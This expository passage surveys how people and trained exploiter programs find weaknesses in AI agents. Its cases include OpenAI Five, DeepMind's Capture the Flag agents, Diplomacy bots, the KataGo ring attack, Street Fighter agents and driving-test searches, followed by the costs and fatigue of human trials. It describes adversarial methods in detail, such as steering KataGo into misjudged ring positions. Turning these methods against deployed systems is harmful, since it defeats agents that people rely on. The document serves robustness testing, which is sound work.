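By April 2019, OpenAI had an agent for the full game, OpenAI Five, which could play 17 of the 117 heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes how it beat the world champions, OG, two games to none. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG opened with an unusual lineup to exploit what its players thought were the agent's problems with early ambushes and randomness.

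Five days later, OpenAI opened the agent to the public for a little over three days. It already knew that people could exploit its one-against-one agent, and when it announced the event, it asked how far anyone could exploit or reliably beat the new one (OpenAI, 2019). On a personal blog, Irpan (2019) predicted that somebody would find a "cheese strategy" (gamers' slang for a low-skill trick) that the agent couldn't handle.

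3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. Berner and colleagues report that the agent lost 42 of them, or 0.58 percent, to 29 different teams. But 3,140 of the agent's 7,215 wins were games that people abandoned, sometimes right after choosing heroes, before any fighting. People won 42 of the 4,117 games they played to the end, or 1.02 percent. If they had finished every game, they would probably have won between 0.58 and 1.02 percent, since people mostly quit when they were losing.

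Teams played about 2.3 games on average, including abandoned ones, so a typical team had little chance to learn from its mistakes. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that teams with at least one win had a success rate of 24 percent, which implies that they played about six games each. This rate is higher than the overall rate partly because it leaves out every team that never won. But the extra games may also have helped, and the winners were very good, with an average skill rating of 6,500.

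ONE Esports, a gaming news site, describes how one team beat the agent ten games in a row. Dota 2's map has three main paths between the bases, and the team's players spread out along them to attack buildings, avoiding the large group battles at which the agent excelled. They killed the agent's creeps before they reached the team's base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the agent's heroes made little progress even when they got through. The players also used invisibility to escape ambushes and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. The agent was slow to defend its Ancient, the structure a team must protect to stay in the game, and the players destroyed it quickly once they had exposed it.

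Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams each won three games in a row. That doesn't quite fit the official totals, which leave 32 wins for the 28 teams other than the ten-win team. After one win for each of those teams, only four wins remain, but three streaks of three would need six. Players moving between teams might explain the mismatch, since GamesBeat counts 115 individual winners and 29 separate teams of five would have had 145. In any case, few teams won more than once.

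### Was OpenAI Five exploitable?

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect programs with hand-written rules. The evidence largely supports his claim. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had turned off the agent's learning, so it did not adapt to its opponents. Players traded ideas on Reddit and Discord. If someone had found a trick as simple as leading the creeps away, it should have spread within hours and produced hundreds of wins.

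However, an exploit that is hard to carry out is still an exploit. A team needs to win about 93 percent of its games to have an even chance of winning ten in a row. A team with the 24 percent success rate of winning teams would be very unlikely to have such a streak by luck. OpenAI asked whether anyone could reliably beat the agent, and at least one team seems to have done so. The average result across 3,193 teams doesn't measure exploitability, and even the best team's record gives only a lower limit on it.

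One possible cause of the ten wins is that hand-written rules controlled some of the agent's behavior, including the order in which it bought items. Brockman, quoted by ONE Esports, called these scripted parts a clear weakness that more training wouldn't change, but thought the agent could still learn to deal with invisibility. A developer could test how much each part of the team's approach mattered by replaying it without invisibility, or without the items for damaging buildings.

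People found these openings with far less play than OpenAI Five had in training. The agent had played about 45,000 simulated years of games in ten months, at an average of 250 years a day. The public's games, including those in which people played alongside the agent, totaled 10.7 years, which is about an hour of training at that rate. During training, the agent played 80 percent of its games against its current self and the rest against past versions. People used their games to try strategies that those opponents may seldom have tried.

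### Learning the map in Capture the Flag

Two testers with plenty of time can also learn a lot about an agent. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that DeepMind trained to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The researchers trained 30 agents together, so that each faced more varied opponents than it would by playing copies of itself, and generated a new map for every game.

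In a tournament with 40 experienced players, two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than two people did. No all-human team beat a pair of agents. The researchers then asked two professional game testers to look for a way to beat one fixed pair. Unlike the tournament players, the testers could talk to each other.

The testers began on one especially complex map that the agents hadn't trained on. In exploratory games, they drew maps of the agents' preferred routes. They then coordinated their movements to avoid those routes while carrying the flag. After six hours, they were winning consistently.

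The researchers next gave the testers a different random map in each game, as in the agents' training. The testers could no longer find a consistently winning strategy. Even after 12 hours of practice, they won 25 percent of games and drew 6.3 percent. They still did much better than the tournament players had against a pair of agents, so practice, professional skill and conversation had probably helped.

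The testers played on the fixed map first, so lack of practice doesn't explain why they did worse on the random maps. Their drawings of the agents' routes were useless on a new layout, which could explain the difference. But the fixed map was also unusually complex, and the agents may have played worse there from the start. Jaderberg and colleagues could have tested these two explanations by giving the testers six hours on an ordinary map from the random generator. If the testers had won consistently there too, repeated play on one map would have been enough to beat the agents.

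IEEE Spectrum describes the fixed-map result as a win in a well-studied set-piece battle and says that real life rarely offers such opportunities. Generals do rarely get them, but people who face the same software in the same building every day get them more often.

### Conditions that help people find a weakness

Repetition probably explains much of the difference between professionals and the public. In 2017, professionals played a few games each against an agent that kept changing, and OG had only two games to test its theories about OpenAI Five. OG may have been right about some of the weaknesses but lacked the time to learn how to exploit them. Repetition isn't always necessary, since Pajkatt needed only three games. But testers who don't want to rely on luck should keep one version of the agent available, even after developers have produced a better one.

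Repeated attempts to beat an agent are more useful when the starting conditions are fixed. The Smash Bros. network always played the same character on the same platform, the 2017 Dota 2 agent always started in the same position, and the Capture the Flag testers succeeded on one map. In OpenAI Five's games, the heroes varied from game to game, and most attempts to exploit the agent failed. That agent had also trained for much longer than its predecessor, so the variety of heroes may only partly explain why those attempts failed.

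People also need permission to play strangely. The Delft merging study told participants to drive as usual. Under an instruction like that, nobody would have crouched at the edge of a platform or run around a map with dozens of creeps in pursuit. The prizes at the 2017 event rewarded any win, however odd, so players had no reason to play conventionally. After finding a strange tactic, a tester can ask whether it matters outside the game.

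A large crowd helps when few people can find a weakness. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams (0.9 percent) in the OpenAI Five Arena won a game. A developer who had invited ten of those teams at random would have had about a 9 percent chance of seeing the agent lose at all, and would have needed 76 teams for an even chance. Stronger players would have improved the odds, and so would more time, as the two Capture the Flag testers showed. A developer who can do only one of the two, thousands of brief tests or a few long investigations, should consider whether finding the likely weakness depends on a rare idea or on patient study.

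Shared notes save people from rediscovering the same trick, but they also make wins a poor measure of how many failure modes an agent has. If 50 players win with a method they read about online, the developer has found only one failure mode. Notes can also narrow the search, because people who want a prize will repeat a known trick instead of looking for another. A developer can pay only for distinct failures, and can also keep some testers away from the discussion so that they search independently.

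## Trained opponents compared with human opponents

People found weaknesses in the Dota 2 and Capture the Flag agents by guessing which situations the agents had rarely met and trying them. Developers can automate this search by training a second program to beat the agent. In Diplomacy and Street Fighter, researchers tested the same family of agents against both people and trained opponents. In Go, a trained opponent found a weakness, and people then learned to use it.

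### Best response and exploitability

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors and chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1 point and a loss costs 1. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. No other strategy earns more, so always playing paper is the *best response* to this agent. If *v*(σ, π) is the average score of an opponent σ against a frozen agent π, then

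BR(π) = arg max_σ *v*(σ, π).

Exploitability measures how much a player gains by switching to the best response. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, use a definition that also covers games with more than two players:

*e*(π) = (1/*N*) Σ_i [max_σ *v*_i(σ, π_−i) − *v*_i(π)].

Here *N* is the number of players, and *v*_i(π) is player *i*'s average score when everyone plays like the agent. The first term is player *i*'s score after switching to the best response while the others, π_−i, keep playing like the agent. Two copies of the rock-paper-scissors agent average 0 against each other, and either could gain 0.25 by switching, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25.

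A very strong player may never collect that gain. Perfect play in rock-paper-scissors means choosing at random, which only breaks even against this agent. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) report a similar result in Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker that a computer can solve exactly. A nearly perfect program played an easily exploited agent and won only 30 percent of what a best response would have won. A champion's narrow win or loss is therefore weak evidence of how badly someone could beat the agent by targeting its habits.

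To train a learned exploiter, a developer freezes the agent and treats its moves as part of the environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning then applies, because only the exploiter is still changing. The exploiter plays the agent repeatedly, and training makes the moves that led to good results more likely.

The exploiter's score is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because the best response scores at least as high as any opponent the developer trains. In small games, researchers can calculate the maximum score and compare the exploiter's score with it. Against trained agents, the neural-network exploiters built by Timbers and colleagues reached 93 percent of the maximum in Leduc poker and 97 percent in Liar's Dice.

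Trained exploiters were less reliable in a simplified Texas hold'em. Against a player that always calls, the trained exploiter found 69 percent of the possible gain, while a search method with built-in poker knowledge found 99 percent. Against a player that moves at random, the trained exploiter found 99 percent and the search method 65 percent. In a large game, nobody can calculate the maximum gain, so a developer can't tell how close a trained exploiter has come to it.

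Training an exploiter can also fail completely. In chess, the exploiter learned to beat an early version of an agent but not later ones. Timbers and colleagues think it never won by chance against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. They also point out that a strong chess program with one fatal weakness is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. It therefore makes sense to report how much training the exploiter needed as well as how often it won.

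### Experts and exploiters in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers. They write orders for their armies and fleets in secret, and the orders all take effect at once. A player wins by holding 18 centers, which is very hard without temporary help from rivals. In the "no-press" version that Gray and colleagues studied, players can't exchange messages, so they can cooperate only through their moves. The seven scores in a game add up to 100 percent, so break-even is one-seventh, or 14.3 percent.

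The researchers first trained a network, called the blueprint, to imitate people in 46,148 online games. Their full agent, SearchBot, adds a search before each move. It considers likely orders for every player, estimates the results if everyone plays like the blueprint afterward, and looks for a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

The winner and runner-up of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention were then invited to look for weaknesses in the agents. In each game, one expert played against six copies of the same agent. The experts played 35 games against each agent, five with each of the seven powers. They scored 39.1 percent against DipNet, an older agent trained by imitation.

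The learned exploiter also faced six copies of the network it was attacking. It began as another copy and improved by reinforcement learning. SearchBot was too slow to train against because it needs at least a minute per turn, so the researchers trained a fast network to imitate it and attacked that instead. They also tested BRBot, which needs no extra training. Each turn, it picks the orders that would score best if the other six played like the blueprint.

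| Attacker | Score against the blueprint | Score against SearchBot |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 22.5% | 5.7% |
| Learned exploiter | at least 54% | not trained; at least 42% against the fast imitation |
| BRBot | 69.3% | 11.1% |

The exploiter did far better against the blueprint than the experts did. Even so, its 54 percent is probably well short of the maximum, given BRBot's 69.3 percent. The comparison is inexact because BRBot played against a version of the blueprint that chose its moves less randomly. Gray and colleagues had picked the more random version for the exploiter because it was harder to exploit.

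Luck can noticeably affect an average over 35 games. SearchBot's score in a separate set of 116 online games had a standard error of 3.2 points, so single-game scores typically vary by about 34 points. If the experts' games varied as much, their 35-game average has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Their 22.5 percent is then only about 1.4 standard errors above break-even, so they may not have found a weakness in the blueprint. Luck can't plausibly explain the 31-point gap between them and the exploiter.

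Unequal practice might explain part of the difference. The experts had five games with each power to learn how the blueprint played, while the exploiter kept playing until its training ended. The exploiter also started with the blueprint's own network, which gave it a detailed model of how its opponents would move. The professional testers in Capture the Flag needed six hours on one map before they won consistently. Nobody knows what the Diplomacy experts would have scored after 100 games with one power.

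With each power, the expert also played the agents in a fixed order, first DipNet, then the blueprint, then SearchBot. Practice should have helped most against SearchBot, so the 5.7 percent is more impressive. But the experts may have been tired by then, or may have kept using tricks that worked on the weaker agents. Playing the agents in random order would have separated these effects from the agents' strength.

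Two experts didn't exploit SearchBot in 35 games, which is weaker evidence than Gray and colleagues need to call it unexploitable by expert humans. The 42 percent against the fast imitation doesn't establish whether SearchBot can be exploited, since the imitation plays worse and may have weaknesses that SearchBot lacks. One practical check would be to have the exploiter trained on the imitation play a few dozen games against SearchBot itself, since a minute per turn is too slow for training but not for a short match.

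In the 116 online games, SearchBot played anonymously on a Diplomacy website against six people at a time and scored 26.6 percent. It won 16 games, drew 43 and lost 57, and ranked 17th of 901 players. Its opponents didn't know they were facing a program, so they couldn't target its habits, and the games measure how it does against people playing normally. Gray and colleagues note that players might adapt if the agent became common, which is why they measured exploitability separately.

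### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by self-play, is far stronger than any human professional when it has time to search ahead.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained exploiters against frozen copies of KataGo. The exploiters started as randomly initialized networks, which would have lost every game to the finished KataGo and learned little. They therefore played early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved to stronger ones as they improved. They could also run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

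The first exploiter beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo moved without searching ahead. It had learned to build positions in which KataGo passed too early, ending the game while the exploiter was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained against another Go program had found a similar scoring weakness. Human players would have removed the exploiter's doomed stones from the board and awarded the game to the program, so such a weakness may matter only to the people who maintain the scoring software.

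Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new exploiter, which found a weakness in KataGo's play. The exploiter places a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds until its own stones form a ring. The exploiter then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it until it can capture the whole ring, which has enough stones to decide the game. KataGo could save the ring by capturing some of the stones around or inside it, but it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until just before the capture.

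This exploiter won 97 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72 percent of games when it examined 10 million positions per move. The exploiter beats KataGo only by steering it into positions that it evaluates incorrectly. A novice on the research team beat the exploiter, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, the exploiter ranked at about the level of a beginner.

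Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before. This is good evidence that ordinary use can miss a serious failure for years. It is weaker evidence about deliberate human testing, because most of these users were practicing or analyzing games and had no reason to spend months playing strangely against it.

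A developer could easily have stopped the training run too soon. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the exploiter made little progress for several hundred GPU-days of training, then abruptly found a strategy that worked even when KataGo searched deeply. An exploiter that started from KataGo's own network, already a strong player, made no progress in 50 million training steps.

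### People learn the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the exploiter's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest on the KGS Go server at the time. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. Other players reproduced the attack on KataGo and several other Go programs.

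The human player, Pelrine, was better than the exploiter at using the attack against new opponents. Without further training, the exploiter won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs. It chooses its moves by predicting what KataGo would do, so its predictions are often wrong against a different program. Pelrine, who understood the goal as surrounding a ring, could adjust and beat Leela Zero too. People could then describe the failure mode and look for it elsewhere.

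In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for a small share of its self-play games. They added more of these positions as online players found new versions of the trick. The original exploiter soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 percent of games against the May 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions and tried a stronger defense of their own, alternating for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The table gives the win rates of the attackers that did best when the defended program searched deeply.

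| Defended program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 positions per move | Attacker's wins at 65,536 | Attacker's computing cost, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 59% | 42% | 26% |

All these attackers used some form of the ring. People find the versions similar and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn to defend against each one almost separately. Counting every new attacker as a new failure mode would therefore greatly overstate how much the later searches discovered. The clearest exception is the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. That attacker won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version, though only when KataGo searched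 far fewer positions, 512 per move.

The defenses gave some protection. A new attacker trained against the nine-round program won 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 percent at 4,096. But the original, undefended KataGo beat the nine-round program in 66 percent of games, so the defenses seem to have weakened its play.

KataGo's developer had suggested that the program's type of neural network might cause the weakness, because it evaluates groups of stones from local patterns. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a different type, a vision transformer, but an adapted attacker beat it in 78 percent of games. They now suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program may seldom face an opponent that tests how it evaluates rings of stones.

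### Which attacks a person can repeat

The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes Pelrine's attempts to reproduce the later attacks against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The gift attack worked when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched 256 or 512 positions per move, Pelrine could set up the right shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the gift. The trained attacker seems to balance the value of moves across the whole board in a way that is hard for a person to learn.

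One ring attack took Pelrine more than 20 attempts before it worked at 512 positions per move. Another, which aims for a larger ring, worked after only two failures at 4,096. According to the website, people can learn the larger ring much more easily. That may be true, but Pelrine tried it after practicing the other attack, and deliberately used features that had helped in earlier attacks. Two experts starting with different attacks would give a fairer comparison.

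These attempts separate weaknesses that anyone with patience could exploit from those that currently need software. The distinction matters if the agent will face only unaided people, but an opponent who can run a trained attacker and copy its moves could exploit both kinds.

### Street Fighter

Ding's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes a study, first published in *FightLadder* (2024), in which people and learned exploiters both tried to beat agents playing Street Fighter II. Ding and colleagues trained the agents in several ways, including against copies of themselves and against large groups of varied opponents. They then froze the best agents and trained an exploiter against each.

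The exploiters won between 88 and 100 percent of the time on average. Agents trained against varied opponents were only slightly harder to exploit than one trained solely against the game's built-in computer opponent. Human players also found that they could beat the agents "rather consistently" by staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moments.

Ding doesn't give the number of human players or their win rate, so we can't tell from the study which search worked better. The agents were also easy to beat, since the built-in opponent could defeat most of them. Training produced a win rate for each agent, while the human players found a tactic, low kicks, that can be described in a sentence. A developer could script an actor to use low kicks, run it for 100 rounds against every agent, and see whether the exploiters had been winning in the same way.

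### Searching for crashes that mean something

An unrestricted best response is useless for testing driving agents. Any car will crash if another driver is determined to ram it, so every driving agent is fully exploitable. A tester has to look for traffic that behaves as real traffic might and makes the agent crash when it could have avoided the crash.

AdvSim, which researchers at Uber and the University of Toronto introduced in 2021, starts from a recorded scene and changes how nearby cars move. It varies their acceleration and steering within physical limits and alters the recorded laser-scanner data to match. The complete driving system, from detecting objects to choosing a path, then runs on the altered scene. A search program scores the result for collisions and other bad driving and uses the scores to choose the next changes, without needing access to the inside of the driving system.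 Such a search can keep the altered cars off the path that the original car took in the recording, which guarantees that at least one safe route existed.

Physical limits alone still allow strange behavior, such as a car swerving across two lanes for no reason. STRIVE, which researchers at Stanford, Nvidia and other institutions introduced in 2022, discourages such behavior by using a model trained on recorded traffic. The model represents each car's possible movements with a short list of numbers. STRIVE adjusts those numbers to make a car collide with the agent, while penalizing movements to which the model assigns a low probability.

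STRIVE then holds the other cars' movements fixed and searches for a path the agent could have taken to avoid the crash. If it finds none, it treats the crash as unavoidable and discards the scene. It groups the remaining scenes by type of collision, so a developer can see whether the agent has one problem or several. The developer can also use these scenes to adjust the agent.

Both safeguards have gaps. A movement that is likely in recorded traffic may be an unlikely response to this particular agent, and realism scores for traffic have the same limitation. The search for a safe path can use the attacking car's entire future movement, while a driver would have seen only the start of it. An attentive person might therefore also have crashed in some of the scenes that pass the test.

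Tseng and colleagues propose calling a Go program "human-robust" if there is no point at which an ordinarily skilled person could take over and, without hindsight, reliably do much better. KataGo fails this standard because an amateur can see how to save the ring. A team testing a driving agent could apply the same standard by having people drive the agent's car in a simulator, in the scenes that STRIVE keeps. If most of them avoid the crash, the agent has a fault worth fixing, but if most of them crash too, the scene is probably too hard to be a fair test.

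Searches can also change the starting situation in a game. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for situations in which an agent plays badly. It does this without the opponent training that the Go attacks required. MADRID uses a quality-diversity method, which tries to collect many different bad cases instead of only the worst one. This suits a tester who wants a list of failure modes more than a single win rate.

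### Choosing a search and combining the two

An opponent trained to exploit the agent is the better choice when the agent runs fast, the simulator can score success automatically, and the failure may require a long series of moves that look pointless. The ring attack on KataGo fits that description. A person who tried it might have given up long before the first capture, because KataGo appears to be winning for most of the game.

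Human opponents are more useful than trained ones when the agent is too slow to train against, as SearchBot was, or when exploiting its weakness takes actions that the training setup doesn't allow. In Dota 2, for example, an exploiter restricted to OpenAI's approved shopping lists could never have bought an early magic wand. Before relying on an exploiter, a developer should check which actions it can take that the agent's training partners couldn't.

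In the Go work, human and trained opponents made up for each other's weaknesses. The exploiter found the ring, people turned it into a tactic that worked on other programs, and new exploiters then showed that KataGo's repair had failed. A developer who tested only with the original exploiter would have thought the repair had worked.

A team that wants to copy this method and also measure unique yield should let the human testers search before they see the exploiter's games, because afterward nobody can tell what they would have found alone. Pelrine's wins show that a person can use the ring attack, but the trained exploiter found it. After the independent search, the team can share the exploiter's records with the testers and ask them to reproduce each attack, explain it and try it on the repaired agent.

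## Fatigue, practice and the cost of human trials

A person testing an agent changes within an hour, unlike a trained exploiter, which can play the agent millions of times without getting tired. These changes affect which failures a test finds. By their fortieth merge, participants in the Delft study had practiced with the pedals, formed opinions about the green car and grown tired of the headset. Anyone planning a human test has to separate the effects of these changes from the agent's behavior, and decide how many people to pay and for how long.

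### What changes during a session

People usually get better at the controls fastest at the beginning. Someone new to a simulator brakes too hard or drifts out of the lane, so some of the early crashes have nothing to do with the agent. When those crashes stop, a frozen agent can seem to have become safer.

People also adapt to the agent. In a test of normal behavior, this tends to hide failures, as when Delft participants learned to keep their distance from the controller's cars. When people are trying to make the agent fail, adapting helps them find failures, because they stop wasting time on attacks that don't work.

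Tiredness slows reactions and makes people check their surroundings less. Scarì and colleagues suspect that headset fatigue made participants turn their heads less in later merges. That would have affected the study's eye-tracking measure of workload, because the researchers calculated gaze direction partly from head angle. A driver too tired to keep looking would have appeared to find the merge easy. Participants mentioned the fatigue, but the researchers didn't measure it, so they can't correct for it.

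The effects of boredom are harder to predict, because a bored participant may stop paying attention or may start experimenting with the agent and find something new. In a customer-service test, someone on their fourth task may skim the instructions and cause a failure by leaving out a condition.

The effects of practice and fatigue can also cancel each other out. In this invented table, 100 people each drive 40 merges against a frozen agent, and each row covers 1,000 merges.

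| Merges | Crashes from inexperience | Crashes from tiredness | Crashes caused by the agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 11–20 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 21–30 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| 31–40 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

A tester who compared the first ten merges with the last ten would see 30 crashes in each and conclude that the drivers hadn't changed. If the test had stopped after 20 merges, crashes would have seemed to be falling. The agent's own crash rate is 1 percent throughout.

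### Simulator sickness

Simulator sickness forces some people to stop long before they get bored. It is a mixture of nausea, dizziness and eye strain, and one common explanation is that the eyes see movement that the body doesn't feel. Saredakis, Szpak and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Associated With Virtual Reality Sickness in Head-Mounted Displays*, combined 55 articles covering 3,016 people who wore headsets. In the 46 experiments that reported dropouts due to sickness, an average of 15.6 percent of participants left. The true average may be lower, because experiments with no dropouts may not have mentioned them.

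The share of participants who have to stop varies widely between studies. *Development of an ecological, immersive approach to socio-moral reasoning assessment* tested a headset task about moral dilemmas, and only two participants (3 percent) had to stop. *Consumption of a diet high in fat and sugar* studied how students find their way around a virtual environment, and 47 of 120 (39 percent) had to stop because of motion sickness.

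Driving studies also lose many participants to sickness, even without headsets. *Confident but incomplete* used a Volkswagen Golf facing a curved screen, and 13 of 45 participants stopped because they felt sick. Sickness also stopped 7 of 39 in *Personalizing driver safety interfaces via driver cognitive factors inference* and 3 of 23 in *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?*. Experience on real roads doesn't seem to help. In *Effects of decades of physical driving on body movement and motion sickness*, 13 drivers and 8 non-drivers among the 40 participants became sick, a difference that chance could explain. The sick drivers lasted about 14 minutes on average and the sick non-drivers about 24.

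Both the equipment and the task affect how sick participants feel. *Cyber sickness in low-immersive, semi-immersive, and fully immersive virtual reality* reports that 58 percent of its headset group stopped within ten minutes, compared with 17 percent of a group in a room with projected images. Saredakis and colleagues compared headset studies that used a standard symptom questionnaire and found an average score of 28. A score above 20 is supposed to indicate a problem with the simulator, but that threshold comes from military pilots. People who moved through the virtual world with a controller averaged 32.5, while those who physically walked averaged 17. Participants may therefore tolerate walking across a virtual crosswalk better than driving on a virtual highway.

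Longer sessions probably make symptoms worse, though the pooled figures don't show this clearly. Scores averaged 23.5 for sessions under 10 minutes, 33.4 for those of at least 10 but under 20, and 27.4 for those of 20 or more. Saredakis and colleagues note that the middle group had the largest share of games, which cause the most sickness. One large experiment in their review gives a cleaner comparison, with 240 people at each of four durations. The average score rose from 20 after 15 minutes to 26 after 30, 29 after 45 and 32 after an hour. *Can Simulator Sickness Be Avoided?* describes a study of only four people, whose symptoms kept rising for an hour, when two of them quit.

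Spreading the trials over several days may help. In *Analysis of cybersickness in virtual nursing simulation*, symptoms fell over three measurements, especially among older students, which suggests that people adapt. But every extra visit gives participants another chance to drop out. In *Optimising the caffeine nap for counteracting driver sleepiness*, which required six laboratory sessions, 21 of the 26 people who started finished. Only two of the five who withdrew did so because of simulator sickness. The other three had unrelated illnesses or other major life events, or couldn't keep to the schedule.

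Dropouts also change who is in the sample. *Dropout during a driving simulator study* (2015) followed 88 older drivers and concluded that the oldest people, women and anyone with a history of motion sickness may be especially likely to leave. Saredakis and colleagues found no link with sex and fewer symptoms in older groups, but they had only four older samples, totalling 64 people, and three of the four used gentle scenery. The study of older drivers is therefore the better guide for a driving test. A team that wants to know how its agent copes with 75-year-old drivers may recruit enough of them but have few who finish.

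Uneven dropout can distort a comparison even when the groups start out alike. *Medical Marijuana Initiation and Simulated Driving Performance Among Mid-to-Late-Life Adults* enrolled 44 people, and only 18 completed both driving tests. Sickness ended the first drive for 8 of 23 people in the marijuana group and 14 of 21 in the control group. The same could happen when testing two driving agents. If one brakes abruptly and makes people ill, only those less prone to sickness will still be driving by the end, and its later results will look better than they should. Reporting dropouts separately for each agent and keeping the data from before people quit would reveal the problem.

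Dropouts spoil more sessions when simulators are linked, because every participant has to finish. If each person has a 15.6 percent chance of dropping out, both members of a pair will finish 0.844² = 71 percent of the time, so researchers would need to start with about 14 pairs to get ten complete ones. With four people in headsets, about half the sessions would lose someone.

### Separating fatigue from practice

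The simplest precaution is to randomize the order of conditions. If a participant meets the human driver in the first 20 merges and the controller in the last 20, practice and tiredness both contribute to the measured difference between the two. The Delft team mixed its four conditions at random. Randomization balances the effects of order over many participants, but with only ten pairs, chance could still put more of one condition at the end, when people were most tired. Dividing the 40 merges into ten blocks of four, with each condition once per block, would have prevented this.

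Random order doesn't stop one trial from affecting the next. A driver frightened during a merge with the controller may be more cautious in the next merge, even when a person is driving the other car. A team can check for this by comparing merges that follow a controller merge with those that follow a human one. If they differ much, it is safer to test the controller and the human drivers with separate groups of participants, although this takes more people.

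Practice trials keep the period of fastest learning out of the recorded data. The Delft participants drove ten practice merges against each other, so they got used to the wheel, pedals and headset without meeting the controller. The recorded merges therefore still included their first reactions to it. This is the right choice if real drivers will meet the agent without warning. In a search by experts, practice against the agent is part of the work, and the team should record it too.

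A break helps distinguish tiredness from practice because people recover quickly but don't immediately forget what they have learned. For this, a tester needs a *baseline trial*, an identical task repeated at several points in the session. In a driving test, the task could be responding to a scripted car that always brakes at the same place. The agent under test takes no part, so any change in the response must come from the participant or the equipment.

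Suppose a driver takes 1.0 seconds to react at the start, 1.2 seconds just before a break and 0.9 seconds just after it. If the break removed all the fatigue and none of the skill, practice had made the driver 0.1 seconds faster and fatigue had made them 0.3 seconds slower. Without the trial after the break, the tester would have seen only the net slowdown of 0.2 seconds.

Baseline trials can also correct the results. For a measurement *y* taken at time *t*, between baselines *b*₁ at the start and *b*₂ at time *T*, the corrected value is

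*y* − [*b*₁ + (*t*/*T*)(*b*₂ − *b*₁)].

Halfway between baseline measurements of 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, the expected reaction time is 1.1 seconds, so a reaction of 1.4 seconds to the agent's car at that point is 0.3 seconds slower than expected. The formula assumes that reaction time changes steadily, which is reasonable over ten minutes but less so over an hour. Measuring baselines also adds driving time. In *Personalizing driver safety interfaces via driver cognitive factors inference*, participants drove two baseline laps in addition to four laps with the safety systems being tested, so a third of the laps went to the baseline.

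### What a human trial costs

The Delft gift cards came to €300 for 20 people, or about 38 cents for each person's part in a merge. A merge between two participants cost 75 cents because it used two people's time. The human comparison cost €150 in total, and the 400 merges with the controller cost the other €150.

Compensation varied in other studies. *The effect of viewing-only, reaching, and grasping on size perception*, a headset experiment, paid 40 Australian dollars per participant. Of its 20 participants, 3 withdrew during training because of sickness and the researchers excluded 2 more, so if everyone received the full amount, each usable participant cost about 53 dollars. The students in the navigation study received course credit. *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?* used a complete Range Rover surrounded by eight projectors and did not pay its volunteers.

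Participants' pay is a poor guide to the cost of a driving study. Scarì and colleagues used two eye-tracking headsets, two steering wheels and a separate computer for the controller, but don't give prices. Staff time alone could easily cost more than the gift cards. If a researcher earning €40 an hour spent two hours with each pair, including preparation, that would add €800.

Chat studies need no special equipment, so their costs are easier to estimate. Seshadri and colleagues expected four customer-service tasks to take 35 to 40 minutes. They paid participants in every country the same amount but don't say how much. At an assumed $12 an hour plus a one-third fee for the recruitment platform, four tasks would cost about $10, or $2.50 per conversation.

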